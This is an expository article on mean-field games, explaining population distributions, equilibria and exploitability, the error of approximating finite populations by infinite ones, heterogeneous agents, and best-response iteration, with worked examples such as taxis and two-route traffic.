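# Mean-field games as a model of large populations of learning agents, and the cost of discretising the population distribution

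## What is a mean-field game?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic decisions in a very large population. Each member is too small to affect the whole, but together the members create the conditions that each of them faces. When drivers choose a route to work, for example, one car has no measurable effect on the travel time on a road, but that time depends on how many drivers take the road. Applications of the model include crowds, epidemics, energy production, financial markets and traffic. Researchers also increasingly combine it with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

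Mean-field games are attractive mostly because they reduce computation. A game among many agents becomes very hard to solve as their number grows. A mean-field game replaces the crowd with one representative agent and a distribution, which lists the share of the population in each possible condition, so the work of solving it no longer depends on the number of agents. But the distribution can add computation of its own, because some learning methods have to treat it as something the agent observes and reacts to, and a grid over all possible distributions grows exponentially with the number of conditions an agent can be in.

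### A game among N agents

The starting point is a finite number N of agents who act in time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, every agent is in an individual state s from a finite set S with |S| elements, such as a location, a stock of goods or a stage of an illness. The agent picks an action a from a finite set A, collects a reward r (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability P that depends on its state and action. The reward and the probabilities can also depend on the other agents, which makes this a game.

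An agent's policy, π(a|s), is the rule by which it picks actions. It gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The definition allows randomness because games with finitely many states and actions typically have no equilibrium in which everyone acts deterministically, as Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *Learning in Mean Field Games*.

Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. If the game stops after a fixed number of steps, the total is a plain sum. If it never stops, the sum could be infinite, so rewards are usually discounted. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

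How good an agent's policy is depends on what the other agents do, so no policy is best in isolation. The standard substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its expected total reward by switching while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, an agent may be able to gain by switching, but by no more than ε.

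Searching for an equilibrium directly requires tracking the joint state, which records the state of each individual agent. Two agents with three states each have 3² = 9 joint states. N agents with |S| states each have |S|ᴺ, so 100 agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰. If each of those 100 agents also has three actions, there are 3¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and a table with one entry for each pair of joint state and joint action would need about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ entries. Carmona and Laurière (2026), who open their monograph *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* with this problem, add that neural networks can reduce the storage, but that exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate may still take a lot of data and computation as N grows.

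Limited information, as well as size, makes these games hard to analyse. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, study agents that see their own state and the overall distribution of states, but not the state of each other agent. They point out that no general theory established whether Nash equilibria exist under these conditions, or what form they take.

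### Counting agents instead of naming them

Two assumptions make the problem much smaller. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) state them compactly in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* The game must be symmetric, which means that every agent faces the same rules: the same states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. It must also be anonymous, which means that shuffling the other agents around makes no difference to anyone. If Ann is at the station and Bob is at the port, a third agent is exactly as well off as if they had swapped places. (The vocabulary varies. Laurière and colleagues use "homogeneous" for the first property and treat "symmetric" and "anonymous" as two words for the second.)

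Under anonymity, an agent needs to know only how many of the other agents are in each state. Dividing these counts by N gives the population distribution μ, where μ(s) is the share of agents in state s. Under symmetry, all agents have the same reward function r(s, a, μ) and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a, μ).

A histogram is a list of how many agents are in each state, so each histogram corresponds to a way of placing N identical agents in |S| boxes. For 100 agents and ten states, each placement can be drawn as a row of 100 dots, with nine dividers marking where one box ends and the next begins. The row has 109 positions, and there are C(109, 9) ways to choose the nine that hold dividers. This gives about 4.3 × 10¹² histograms, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. An agent also has to know its own state, which multiplies the count by at most ten.

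| Agents N | States \|S\| | Joint states | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4.3 × 10¹² |
| 200 | 10 | 10²⁰⁰ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 20 | about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰ | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Doubling the number of agents squares the number of joint states but multiplies the number of histograms by only about 400. For a fixed set of states, the number of histograms grows as N to the power |S| − 1, rather than exponentially in N. Going from ten states to twenty, however, multiplies it by more than a billion. Counting the agents in each state instead of tracking each one separately is a big improvement, but 4.3 trillion histograms are still far too many for a table in most practical settings.

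Many real populations break these assumptions. A market with one dominant bank isn't symmetric, and a social network in which people respond only to their friends isn't anonymous, because it matters which people are in which state. Some violations have standard fixes. If the population consists of a few distinct types, each type can have its own distribution. If one player is much larger than the rest, the model can include that player separately, alongside a mean field of small players. But mean-field games are poorly suited to populations in which everyone differs from everyone else in important ways, or in which a handful of particular relationships matter most.

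### The flow of the population

The next step is to let N go to infinity, which removes the randomness of the histogram. Suppose each agent independently ends up in a certain state with probability one half. Among 100 agents, the share in that state typically misses 50% by about five percentage points. Among a million it misses by about 0.05 points. In the limit the share is exactly one half, by the law of large numbers, even though each agent's own path remains random. (Common noise, such as a storm that hits all the agents at once, doesn't average out like this.)

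So if everyone uses the same policy π, the whole future of the distribution follows from its present value. The rule is

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) P(s′|s, a, μₜ).

The right-hand side gives the share of agents in state s′ at the next step as a sum over all states s and actions a. Each term multiplies the share of agents now in s by the fraction of them who choose a and the probability that this choice leads to s′. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting distribution μ₀ gives a sequence μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, called the flow of the population.

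A small example shows the equation at work. Imagine a huge fleet of taxis, each either in the city or at the airport. A taxi in the city heads for the airport with probability 1/2, but the queue there is short of space, so the attempt succeeds only with probability 1 − x, where x is the share of the fleet already at the airport. A taxi at the airport leaves for the city with probability 1/4 and always gets there. The flow equation becomes

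xₜ₊₁ = (3/4) xₜ + (1/2)(1 − xₜ)².

If 20% of the fleet starts at the airport, three quarters of those taxis stay, which is 15% of the fleet. Of the 80% in the city, half try to leave and 80% of those succeed, adding another 32% of the fleet. The airport's new share is 47%, and one step later it is about 49.3%.

The distribution acts as a weight in this calculation, because it determines how many taxis start from each location. It also affects the transition probabilities, because taxis are turned away when the airport is full. If the transition probabilities did not depend on μ, the update would be an ordinary matrix multiplication. Many papers assume this and let the population affect only rewards, which makes the flow much better behaved.

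### One agent against the crowd

Now consider a single agent in this infinite population. It is one of infinitely many, so nothing it does changes μ, and it can take the whole flow as given, like a weather forecast. Its problem is to choose a policy that maximises

J(π; μ) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ],

where E stands for the expected value and the agent's own state moves according to P(s′|s, a, μₜ). This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting over time in a random environment, and textbook methods solve it. With a finite number of steps, the simplest method is backward induction. First work out the best action in each state at the last step, then the best action at the step before, given what the last step will bring, and so on back to the start. For ten states, three actions and twenty steps, this fills in 600 numbers. N no longer appears anywhere.

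A policy that solves the problem is a best response to the flow. The agent is called the "representative agent" because all agents are alike, so its problem represents everyone's.

What remains is to find the right flow. The agent needs a forecast of the population in order to choose a policy, but the population consists of agents making the same choice, so the forecast depends on the policy. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair, a policy and a flow, in which the two agree. The policy has to be a best response to the flow, and the flow has to be the one that arises when everyone uses the policy. Write M(π) for the flow that policy π generates and BR(μ) for the set of best responses to a flow μ. A policy π* is then an equilibrium if

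π* ∈ BR(M(π*)).

Mathematically, π* is a fixed point of the map that takes a policy to the flow it produces and then to the best responses to that flow, so π* is one of the best responses to its own flow.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Suppose everyone uses π, which generates the flow M(π). The exploitability of π is the most that a single agent could gain by deviating from it:

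max over π′ of J(π′; M(π)) − J(π; M(π)).

The flow is the same in both terms, because one deviating agent doesn't change it. The quantity is never negative, since the agent could always stick with π, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. Computing it requires only one best response, so a researcher can check how good a proposed solution is without knowing the true equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues define the same quantity for the game with N agents, where the deviating agent does shift the histogram slightly, and use it to measure how well the infinite model fits a finite population.

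A mean-field game can have several equilibria or none. Suppose agents choose between two bars and each gets a reward equal to the share of people in the same bar. This game has three equilibria: everyone in the first bar, everyone in the second, and an even split. Now suppose the first bar gives a reward of 1 if fewer than half the people are in it and −1 otherwise, while the second always gives 0. This game has no equilibrium, because everybody prefers the first bar when it is less than half full of the population and the second bar otherwise, so no split is stable. The sudden jump in the reward causes this. Yardim and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in μ, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in μ. Under that assumption an equilibrium always exists.

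### Stationary and finite-horizon games

Mean-field games come in several forms, and two of them account for most of the work on learning.

A finite-horizon game lasts a fixed number of steps and starts from a given distribution μ₀, which then changes over time. The policy therefore has to depend on time, even if the rules of the game never change. When a crowd leaves a stadium, for example, a corridor worth avoiding in the second minute, when it is packed, may be the best way out in the tenth. An equilibrium therefore consists of a sequence of policies and a sequence of distributions, with one of each per step.

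A stationary game has no last step, and its population has settled down. There is one distribution μ and one policy π, and the equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions. If everyone uses π, the flow equation must return μ unchanged, and π must maximise an agent's discounted reward given that the distribution stays at μ forever. Individuals keep moving all the same. In the taxi example the stationary share is x = 1/2: at each step one eighth of the fleet arrives at the airport and one eighth leaves it. (The taxis there follow a fixed rule, so this checks only the first condition. An equilibrium would also require that no taxi could earn more with a different rule.)

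The stationary form is simpler to compute, requires storing only one policy, and suits questions about steady conditions. Laurière and colleagues mention macroeconomic models and flocks of birds, where the flock can keep its shape while each bird moves about inside it. But the calculation now produces the starting distribution instead of taking it as given. A stationary equilibrium doesn't describe how, or whether, the population reaches it. If the population is still far from μ, agents using the stationary policy are responding to conditions that don't yet hold.

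With μ fixed, the agent in a stationary game faces an ordinary decision problem, and it can learn a best response without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities beforehand. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic method. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The learner keeps a table of estimates, one per pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it corrects one entry:

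Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 3, the difference is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, so the estimate moves from 2 to 2.17. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values under suitable conditions, one of which is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. For ten states and three actions, the table has thirty entries. If the Q-function also takes the distribution as an input, the table needs entries for each of infinitely many possible μ, so a grid is used to reduce them to a finite number.

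### A game with two routes

A minimal mean-field game has one decision and no movement between states. Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between routes A and B. Both routes get slower as they fill up, and B, the narrower road, slows down twice as fast. If a share p of the drivers takes A, each driver on A gets a reward of −p and each driver on B gets −2(1 − p). The population distribution is the split between the routes, so the single number p describes it completely.

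If everyone takes one route, the other is empty and gives a reward of 0, so the crowded route is not a best response. Drivers must therefore use both routes at equilibrium, which they will do only if both give the same reward. Setting −p = −2(1 − p) gives p = 2/3, so every driver gets a reward of −2/3.

At that split a driver is indifferent, so any policy is a best response, including "always take A". But only the policy of taking A with probability 2/3 also reproduces the split when everyone uses it. This is why the definition of equilibrium requires a policy both to be a best response and to reproduce the split. The example also shows that an equilibrium may require a random policy, since neither deterministic policy is an equilibrium here.

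| Share p on route A | Reward on A | Reward on B | Average reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is the reward on the better route minus the average reward, which is what a driver gains by switching from the common policy to the better route.

### The planner's problem

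A city authority that could assign drivers to routes would look for the split that gives the best average reward. This problem, the cooperative counterpart of the game, is called mean-field control. The planner maximises J(π; M(π)). An agent in the game compares policies while the flow stays fixed, but when the planner considers another policy, everyone switches to it, so the flow changes as well.

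In the two-route game, the equilibrium and the planner's optimum happen to coincide. The average reward is −p² − 2(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 2/3, the equilibrium split. An extra driver on A loses p and also slows down the drivers already there, who together lose another p. The total loss is 2p, twice the driver's own. On B the total loss is 4(1 − p), again twice the driver's own. Selfish drivers equalise p and 2(1 − p), while the planner equalises 2p and 4(1 − p), which gives the same split.

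The equilibrium and the planner's optimum differ if route B is instead a long but wide road that gives a payoff of −1 however many drivers use it. Route A gives −p, which is better than −1 unless everyone uses it, so at equilibrium p = 1 and everybody gets −1. The planner chooses p = 1/2, because an extra driver on A lowers the total payoff by 2p, while one on B lowers it by only 1. Half the drivers then get −1/2 and the other half get −1, for an average of −3/4. Nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium, and half the drivers are better off. But if drivers could choose their own route, those on B would switch to A because it is faster, and the gain would disappear.

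The usual measure of this gap is the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the planner's optimum. As a ratio of costs, it is 1 divided by 3/4 in this example, or 4/3. Laurière and colleagues expect that it typically grows as the agents affect one another more strongly.

The gap can be much larger. Laurière and colleagues describe a mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent who cooperates gets 3c − (1 − c) and an agent who defects gets 4c, where c is the share of cooperators. Defecting always gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, so at equilibrium everyone defects and gets 0. The average reward across the population is 3c, so the planner would have everyone cooperate and get 3.

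The right problem depends on who makes the decisions. Rival traders or commuters call for a game, while the owner of a fleet of robots has a control problem. In the control problem, a planner maximises a single objective and can rewrite the task as a decision process whose state is the distribution μ. An equilibrium of the game generally doesn't maximise anything for the population as a whole. Carmona and Laurière use "mean field reinforcement learning" mainly for the cooperative problem, while other authors apply similar names to games, so readers may need to check which problem a result is about.

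### Origins

Economists studied games with infinitely many small players long before the term "mean-field game" existed. Robert Aumann analysed markets with a continuum of traders in 1964. In 1973 David Schmeidler defined nonatomic games, in which the players are the points of an interval and no single player affects the outcome. He had in mind elections, markets with many small buyers, and drivers choosing among roads. The two-route game above is one of these older games. In 1988 Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal extended the idea to games that unfold over time, which they called "anonymous sequential games".

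Two groups independently developed mean-field games in the mid-2000s, both in continuous time. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), who came from control engineering, based the method in *Large population stochastic dynamic games* on what they named the Nash certainty equivalence principle, under which each agent's control is optimal against the mass effect of the population and the controls together produce that mass effect. This is the fixed point described above. Lasry and Lions (2007), both mathematicians, chose the name *Mean field games* by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the many forces among particles with one average field. Unlike particles, the players are rational and choose strategies using large-scale information that results from everyone's actions. In continuous time, an equilibrium consists of two linked equations. One runs forward and tracks the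 population, like the flow equation here, and the other runs backward and tracks the value of the agent's best choices, like backward induction.

The older nonatomic games represent the whole continuum of players, which causes technical difficulties once each player has its own random path. Laurière and colleagues explain that a mean-field game avoids these difficulties by never representing the continuum. Since all the players are alike, one agent and the population distribution are enough.

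The discrete-time form, which suits reinforcement learning best, developed more slowly. Before Saldi and colleagues studied it, most work allowed only finite or countable sets of states and let the population affect an agent's costs but not its movements. They proved that an equilibrium exists in a much more general setting, where the population can affect both. They also showed that if N agents all adopt the equilibrium policy of the infinite-population game, and N is large enough, the result is close to an equilibrium among policies that depend only on an agent's own state and the time. Their theorem does not specify how large N must be.

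## How closely does the infinite population match a finite one?

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is close to an equilibrium of the game with N agents. The theorem of Saldi and colleagues guarantees this once N is large enough but does not specify how large, so ten thousand drivers could be plenty or far too few. More recent bounds quantify the error, which depends on N, on how long the game lasts, and on whether small imbalances in the population die out or grow.

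### Why agents become nearly independent

Suppose the taxi fleet from the earlier example has only 100 taxis, each of which independently starts at the airport with probability 20%. The share at the airport then typically differs from 20% by four percentage points. If the airport is fuller than expected, every taxi in the city is slightly less likely to get in, so the taxis' next positions are no longer independent. But a city taxi's probability of reaching the airport is about 40%, and chance variation in the queue typically changes it by only two percentage points, so the correlation between two such taxis' next positions is below 0.002. In a fleet of 10,000, it is a hundred times smaller.

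Mathematicians call this effect propagation of chaos. In the physics of gases, "chaos" means a lack of correlation between particles, and it propagates if particles that start out independent stay nearly independent as they interact. *Some ideas about quantitative convergence of collision models* (2009) traces the concept to Mark Kac and explains that, without correlations, the probability distribution of one particle is enough to understand the whole gas. A mean-field game relies on the same idea when it replaces the crowd with a representative agent.

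Formally, chaos holds if, for any fixed number k of agents, their joint distribution approaches that of k independent draws from a single distribution μ as the population size N grows. *Coloured Epidemic Models* (2026) gives this definition along with an equivalence from the work of Alain-Sol Sznitman: chaos holds exactly when the histogram of the whole population converges to μ. A large population is therefore predictable if and only if its agents are nearly independent.

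Kac and Henry McKean proved propagation of chaos without saying how fast the correlations vanish. Graham and Méléard later established a rate of 1/N, which *A new approach to quantitative propagation of chaos* (2011) describes as optimal, for a class of colliding particles. The histogram converges more slowly, at a rate of 1/√N. The variance of the share of agents in a state has two parts, one from the agents' individual randomness and one from the correlations between pairs, and both are of order 1/N. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is of order 1/√N, and halving it requires four times as many agents.

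### How errors compound

That is the error from one round of random moves. In a game with many steps, each step adds new sampling error and also passes on the error from the step before. Write μ̂ₜ for the actual distribution of the N agents at time t, and μₜ for the distribution in the infinite population. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the population dynamics: if two populations use the same policy and their distributions differ by δ, then one step later they differ by at most Lδ. Yardim and colleagues show that when all agents use the same policy,

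E‖μ̂ₜ₊₁ − μₜ₊₁‖ ≤ L · E‖μ̂ₜ − μₜ‖ + c/√N,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences over all states, and c is about 1.25 times the number of states. The first term is the old error, which the dynamics may shrink or stretch. The second is the new sampling error. Starting from an initial error of at most c/√N and applying the inequality repeatedly, the error at the last of H steps is at most c/√N times

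1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹ = (1 − Lᴴ)/(1 − L).

This factor stays bounded when L is below 1, equals H when L is exactly 1, and grows exponentially when L is above 1.

| L | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 187 | 1,182 |
| 2 | 1,023 | about 1.05 million | about 1.07 billion |

The error falls as 1/√N, so offsetting a k-fold increase in error takes k² times as many agents. At L = 1.2 and H = 30, that is about 1.4 million times as many agents as a single step would need.

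In the taxi fleet, if the airport's share is x, the next share is (3/4)x + (1/2)(1 − x)². The slope of this function is x − 1/4, which is at most 3/4 in absolute value, so L = 3/4 and the accumulated error is at most four times the sampling error of one step. With 10,000 taxis, the airport's share differs from the infinite-population forecast by at most two percentage points on average, however long the fleet operates.

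The next question is how much an agent can gain from these errors. Suppose everyone in the finite population uses the mean-field equilibrium policy and one agent considers deviating. In the infinite population, deviating gains nothing. So any gain in the finite game is at most the sum of two errors: the difference between the finite and infinite games in the reward from following the policy, and the same difference for the reward from deviating. Both arise partly because rewards depend on the distribution, which is slightly off at every step. The deviating agent may also move differently, because its transition probabilities depend on the distribution too, and these differences add up over time. Yardim and colleagues conclude that exploitability in the game with N agents is at most of order

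H²(1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1. (The deviating agent also shifts the histogram itself, but that adds only a term of order 1/N.)

### A game with six states

The exponential term in this bound can't be removed in general. Yardim and colleagues show this by constructing a game with six states and two actions in which the mean-field equilibrium fails badly.

Two of the states are Left and Right, and each agent is equally likely to start in either. Each round has two steps. In the first, an agent chooses action A or B and moves to one of the four other states, one for each combination of side and action. In the second, it collects a reward and is then assigned a side for the next round, regardless of the action it chose. The probability of going Left depends on the share x of agents who were on the left. It is 1/2 when x = 1/2 and changes eight times as fast as x, reaching 1 when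 x rises to 9/16 and 0 when x falls to 7/16.

The reward for action A is the share of agents on the agent's own side, divided by the share on the larger side. The reward for action B is the share on the opposite side, divided by the same number. If the two sides are equal, both rewards are 1, and a small bonus for the rarer action makes choosing A or B with equal probability the only equilibrium. In the infinite population, each side always has exactly half the agents, so this policy is optimal at every step.

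In a finite population the initial split is slightly uneven, and the game magnifies the imbalance. Among a billion agents, the share on the left typically differs from 50% by about 0.0016 percentage points. Each round multiplies the gap by about eight, so it grows to 0.013 points, then 0.1, 0.8 and 6.5. The last gap exceeds the threshold of 6.25 points, so in the next round all the agents end up on the same side. This takes ten steps in total, and the population never splits again.

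Once everyone is on one side, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives almost nothing. An agent that keeps flipping its coin averages 1/2 per round, while one that always picks A gets 1. Deviating therefore gains 1/2 per round for the rest of the game, so exploitability grows linearly with H. In a game of 30 steps, ten of the fifteen rounds come after the collapse, so a deviating agent gains about 5 in total. The most it could collect is about 15.

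By the theorem, exploitability in this game is at least of order H unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ, which is about a billion at H = 30. The constants in the proof are loose, so the result describes how the required population grows but doesn't give an exact threshold. With N = 2ᴴ, the proof guarantees a gain of roughly 0.01H − 24, which is positive only for games of more than 2,000 steps. With N fixed at a billion, the guaranteed gain becomes positive at about 125 steps. The round-by-round calculation suggests that the problem begins much earlier. Yardim and colleagues add that a similar construction can raise the required population to nearly Lᴴ, where L here is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities.

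The finite game itself isn't especially difficult. Yardim and colleagues point out that it has another simple policy, the same at every step, whose exploitability per step is at most of order (log N)/H. For long games this policy is close to an equilibrium, but solving only the infinite game would never reveal it, because the situation in which it has an advantage never arises there.

### Long horizons in stationary games

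In a stationary game, the discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agents effectively look. If the dynamics never amplify differences between distributions (L ≤ 1), Yardim and colleagues bound exploitability by a term of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). At γ = 0.9 this term is 1,000/√N, while an agent's total reward is at most 10, so even with L ≤ 1 the bound can be uninformative unless the population is very large.

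Without that condition the rate itself gets worse. For any γ above 1/√2, or about 0.71, there are games in which exploitability is at least of order

N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

The exponent comes from the same kind of collapse. In the stationary version of the six-state game, an imbalance of order 1/√N at least doubles in each two-step round, so it takes about log₂ N steps to spread through the whole population. Rewards after that point are discounted by γ^(log₂ N), which equals N^(−log₂(1/γ)). Adding agents delays the collapse and so reduces the discounted loss, but the delay grows only logarithmically with N.

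At γ = 0.9 the exponent is about −0.15, so halving the bound takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times at the usual 1/√N rate. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many. However, the proof uses a slightly different game for each N, with a bonus for the rarer action that shrinks as the population grows. The theorem therefore shows that no general guarantee can do better, but it doesn't give an example of one fixed game that converges this slowly.

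### When the approximation is safe

The simplest way to avoid the exponential growth is to make the common assumption that the population affects only rewards. The flow equation then never increases the distance between two distributions, so L is at most 1.

If agents don't affect one another's movements and each acts only on its own state and the time, their paths are independent. The error in the histogram then stays of order 1/√N at every step, and exploitability is of order H/√N. The general bound for L = 1, of order H³/√N, is pessimistic here. With H = 20, the factor in front of 1/√N is 20 rather than 8,000.

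This assumption is reasonable for a crowd in which people dislike congestion but can still walk where they want. It fails for the taxis, which can't enter a full airport, and for an epidemic, where the chance of infection depends on how many people are already infected. For errors to stay small in these models, something else must limit them, such as a short horizon or, as in the taxi example, dynamics that damp imbalances.

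An L above 1 is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the approximation is bad, because L measures the largest stretching anywhere on the simplex and the population may never go near that point. In the six-state game, however, the equilibrium is exactly where the dynamics are steepest. The approximation is probably most worrying for populations with a tipping point, such as depositors who may all withdraw their money if enough others do.

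### Continuous states

So far the set of states has been finite. If an agent's state is instead a position in space or a level of wealth and debt, the histogram may converge much more slowly. The error is then usually measured by the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape it should have, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels when moved as efficiently as possible.

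Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, use the following rates for N independent agents, where d is the number of dimensions:

- N^(−1/2) if d = 1
- N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) if d = 2
- N^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more.

In this model, rewards can depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, so d is the number of state dimensions plus the number of action dimensions. If each agent has a position in the plane and chooses a velocity in the plane, then d = 4.

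The slower rates arise because points are spread thinly in a high-dimensional space. When N agents are scattered over a d-dimensional cube, the typical gap between neighbours is about N^(−1/d). A smooth distribution has mass in these gaps, which must move about that far to reach the nearest agent. Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many agents, which is eight times as many in three dimensions, 64 times in six and 1,024 times in ten. For continuous-time games, Yardim and colleagues list an earlier exploitability bound by René Carmona and François Delarue of order N^(−1/(d+4)), where d is the dimension of the state. In three dimensions, halving this bound takes 128 times as many agents.

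The problem remains when the space is divided into cells. For a finite set with m elements, Cont and Hu's bound is √(m/N). With ten cells along each of six dimensions, m is a million, so the bound is informative only if there are well over a million agents. But these rates apply to the whole distribution. If rewards and transitions depend only on an average, such as the mean output of firms in a market, the sampling error in that average is of order 1/√N, whatever the dimension.

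### Agents who are not all alike

All the bounds so far assume that the agents follow identical rules, which is rarely true of people or firms. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games that are only approximately symmetric. They describe the departure from symmetry with two numbers, α for the transition probabilities and β for the rewards, both of which are zero in a perfectly symmetric game. They then build a symmetrised mean-field game from the original and prove that if all N agents use its equilibrium policy, nobody can gain more than an amount of order

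H²(1 − Lᴴ)/((1 − L)√N) + αH²(1 − Lᴴ)/(1 − L) + βH.

The first term is the familiar error from having finitely many agents. The other two don't shrink as N grows, because adding agents doesn't make them more alike. Differences in rewards add at most about β to the error per step. Differences in transition probabilities can be much more harmful, because they move the population away from its predicted path at every step, and the dynamics magnify these deviations just as they magnify sampling error. If L is above 1, even a small α can produce an error that grows exponentially with H.

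The bound also requires that no single agent has a large effect on the others. Yardim and He show that L stays bounded as the population grows if changing one agent's state and action changes any other agent's rewards and transition probabilities by at most order 1/N.

Yardim and He ran experiments comparing a single shared policy with a separate policy for each agent. One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents, ten steps and β of about 0.1. Another was an epidemic with 1,000 agents who differed in how easily they caught the disease, how fast they recovered and how much they disliked isolation, with α and β both about 0.1. Separate policies can in principle represent an exact equilibrium, which a shared policy generally can't. But the separate policies converged poorly in training, while the shared policy quickly reached low exploitability. In these games, treating agents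 as identical evidently caused less error than failing to learn the separate policies.

If the differences are too large to ignore, the modeller can sort the agents into groups and give each group its own distribution and policy. Cont and Hu bound the average exploitability across the population for any such grouping, with one error term for the finite size of the groups and another for the differences within them. Because the bound is on an average, a few unusual agents might still gain a lot by deviating.

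Choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off, since smaller groups are more uniform but have noisier histograms. Cont and Hu illustrate this with firms that make the same product and differ only in what they pay for raw materials. Suppose there are two types of firm in equal numbers. Modelling them separately makes the finite-population part of the bound about 41% larger than treating them all as one average firm. But that part shrinks as 1/√N, while the error from averaging the two costs doesn't shrink at all, so beyond some number of firms the model with two groups has the better bound. The threshold Cont and Hu derive is inversely proportional to the square of the cost difference. If the two costs are half as far apart, it takes four times as many firms before splitting them is sure to pay off. (The comparison is between upper bounds, so the actual errors could rank differently.)

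When there are many types of agent, the number of groups should grow with the population. If agents differ in one characteristic that is spread evenly over an interval, K well-chosen groups reduce the heterogeneity error to order 1/K, while the finite-population error is of order (K/N)^(1/d) for d of at least 3. Balancing the two errors suggests using about N^(1/(d+1)) groups, which gives a total error of order N^(−1/(d+1)). With d = 3 and 10,000 agents, that is about ten groups and an error of order 0.1. Cont and Hu present this as a scaling argument rather than a theorem.

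The alternative is to include the characteristic in each agent's state, so that a single distribution covers all agents. This restores exact symmetry but adds a dimension to the state, and the sampling error becomes N^(−1/(d+1)), the same rate as with groups. With either method, letting agents differ in one more way reduces accuracy about as much as adding one dimension to the state.

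## How is an equilibrium learned, and when is it tractable?

The bounds in the previous section take the mean-field equilibrium as given, but it still has to be found. In the standard version of this problem, the modeller knows the starting distribution μ₀ and there is no common noise. The flow then depends only on the policy, so an agent's policy needs only the time and its own state, and also observing the distribution would not improve it.

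This keeps the tables small. In a game with H steps, the Q-function has H·|S|·|A| entries (600 in the earlier example with ten states, three actions and twenty steps) and the flow has H·|S|. Doubling the number of states doubles the size of both tables, and the calculation doesn't need a grid over distributions.

Laurière and colleagues point out that "learning" has two meanings here. Game theorists use it for a process in which players adjust their behaviour until they reach an equilibrium, while in machine learning it means getting better at a task with data. The methods below are mainly learning in the game theorists' sense. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a computer can carry out each adjustment exactly; otherwise, reinforcement learning can estimate the same quantities from experience.

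### The best-response loop

The simplest method comes straight from the definition of equilibrium. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, call it pure fixed-point iteration:

1. Guess a flow.
2. Compute a best response to it by backward induction.
3. Compute the flow that arises when everyone uses this policy.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new flow.

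If the flow stops changing, the policy is an equilibrium. Each round takes little computation. In the example with ten states, backward induction takes about 6,000 multiplications.

But the loop may never settle. In the two-route game, a driver gets −p on route A and −2(1 − p) on route B, so the equilibrium is p = 2/3. At an even split, route A is better, so the best response is for everyone to take A. That leaves B empty, so everyone switches to B, then back to A, and so on forever. Exploitability is 1/4 at the even split, then alternates between 1 and 2. Starting at p = 2/3 doesn't help if the program breaks ties by picking one route, because the whole population then moves to that route.

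The loop would be certain to converge if each round were a contraction, meaning that for some fixed κ below 1, a round multiplies the distance between any two distributions (or flows) by at most κ. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one equilibrium, which the loop approaches from any starting point. With κ = 1/2, ten rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 1,000.

Contraction is a very strong requirement. Guo and Laurière's sufficient condition is that the Lipschitz constant of the best response, multiplied by a bound on how strongly the flow reacts to the policy, is below 1. For the game with ten states, three actions and twenty steps, that bound is about 10²⁸, even if the population has no effect on transitions. The bound is crude, but the best response would have to be practically constant to satisfy the condition.

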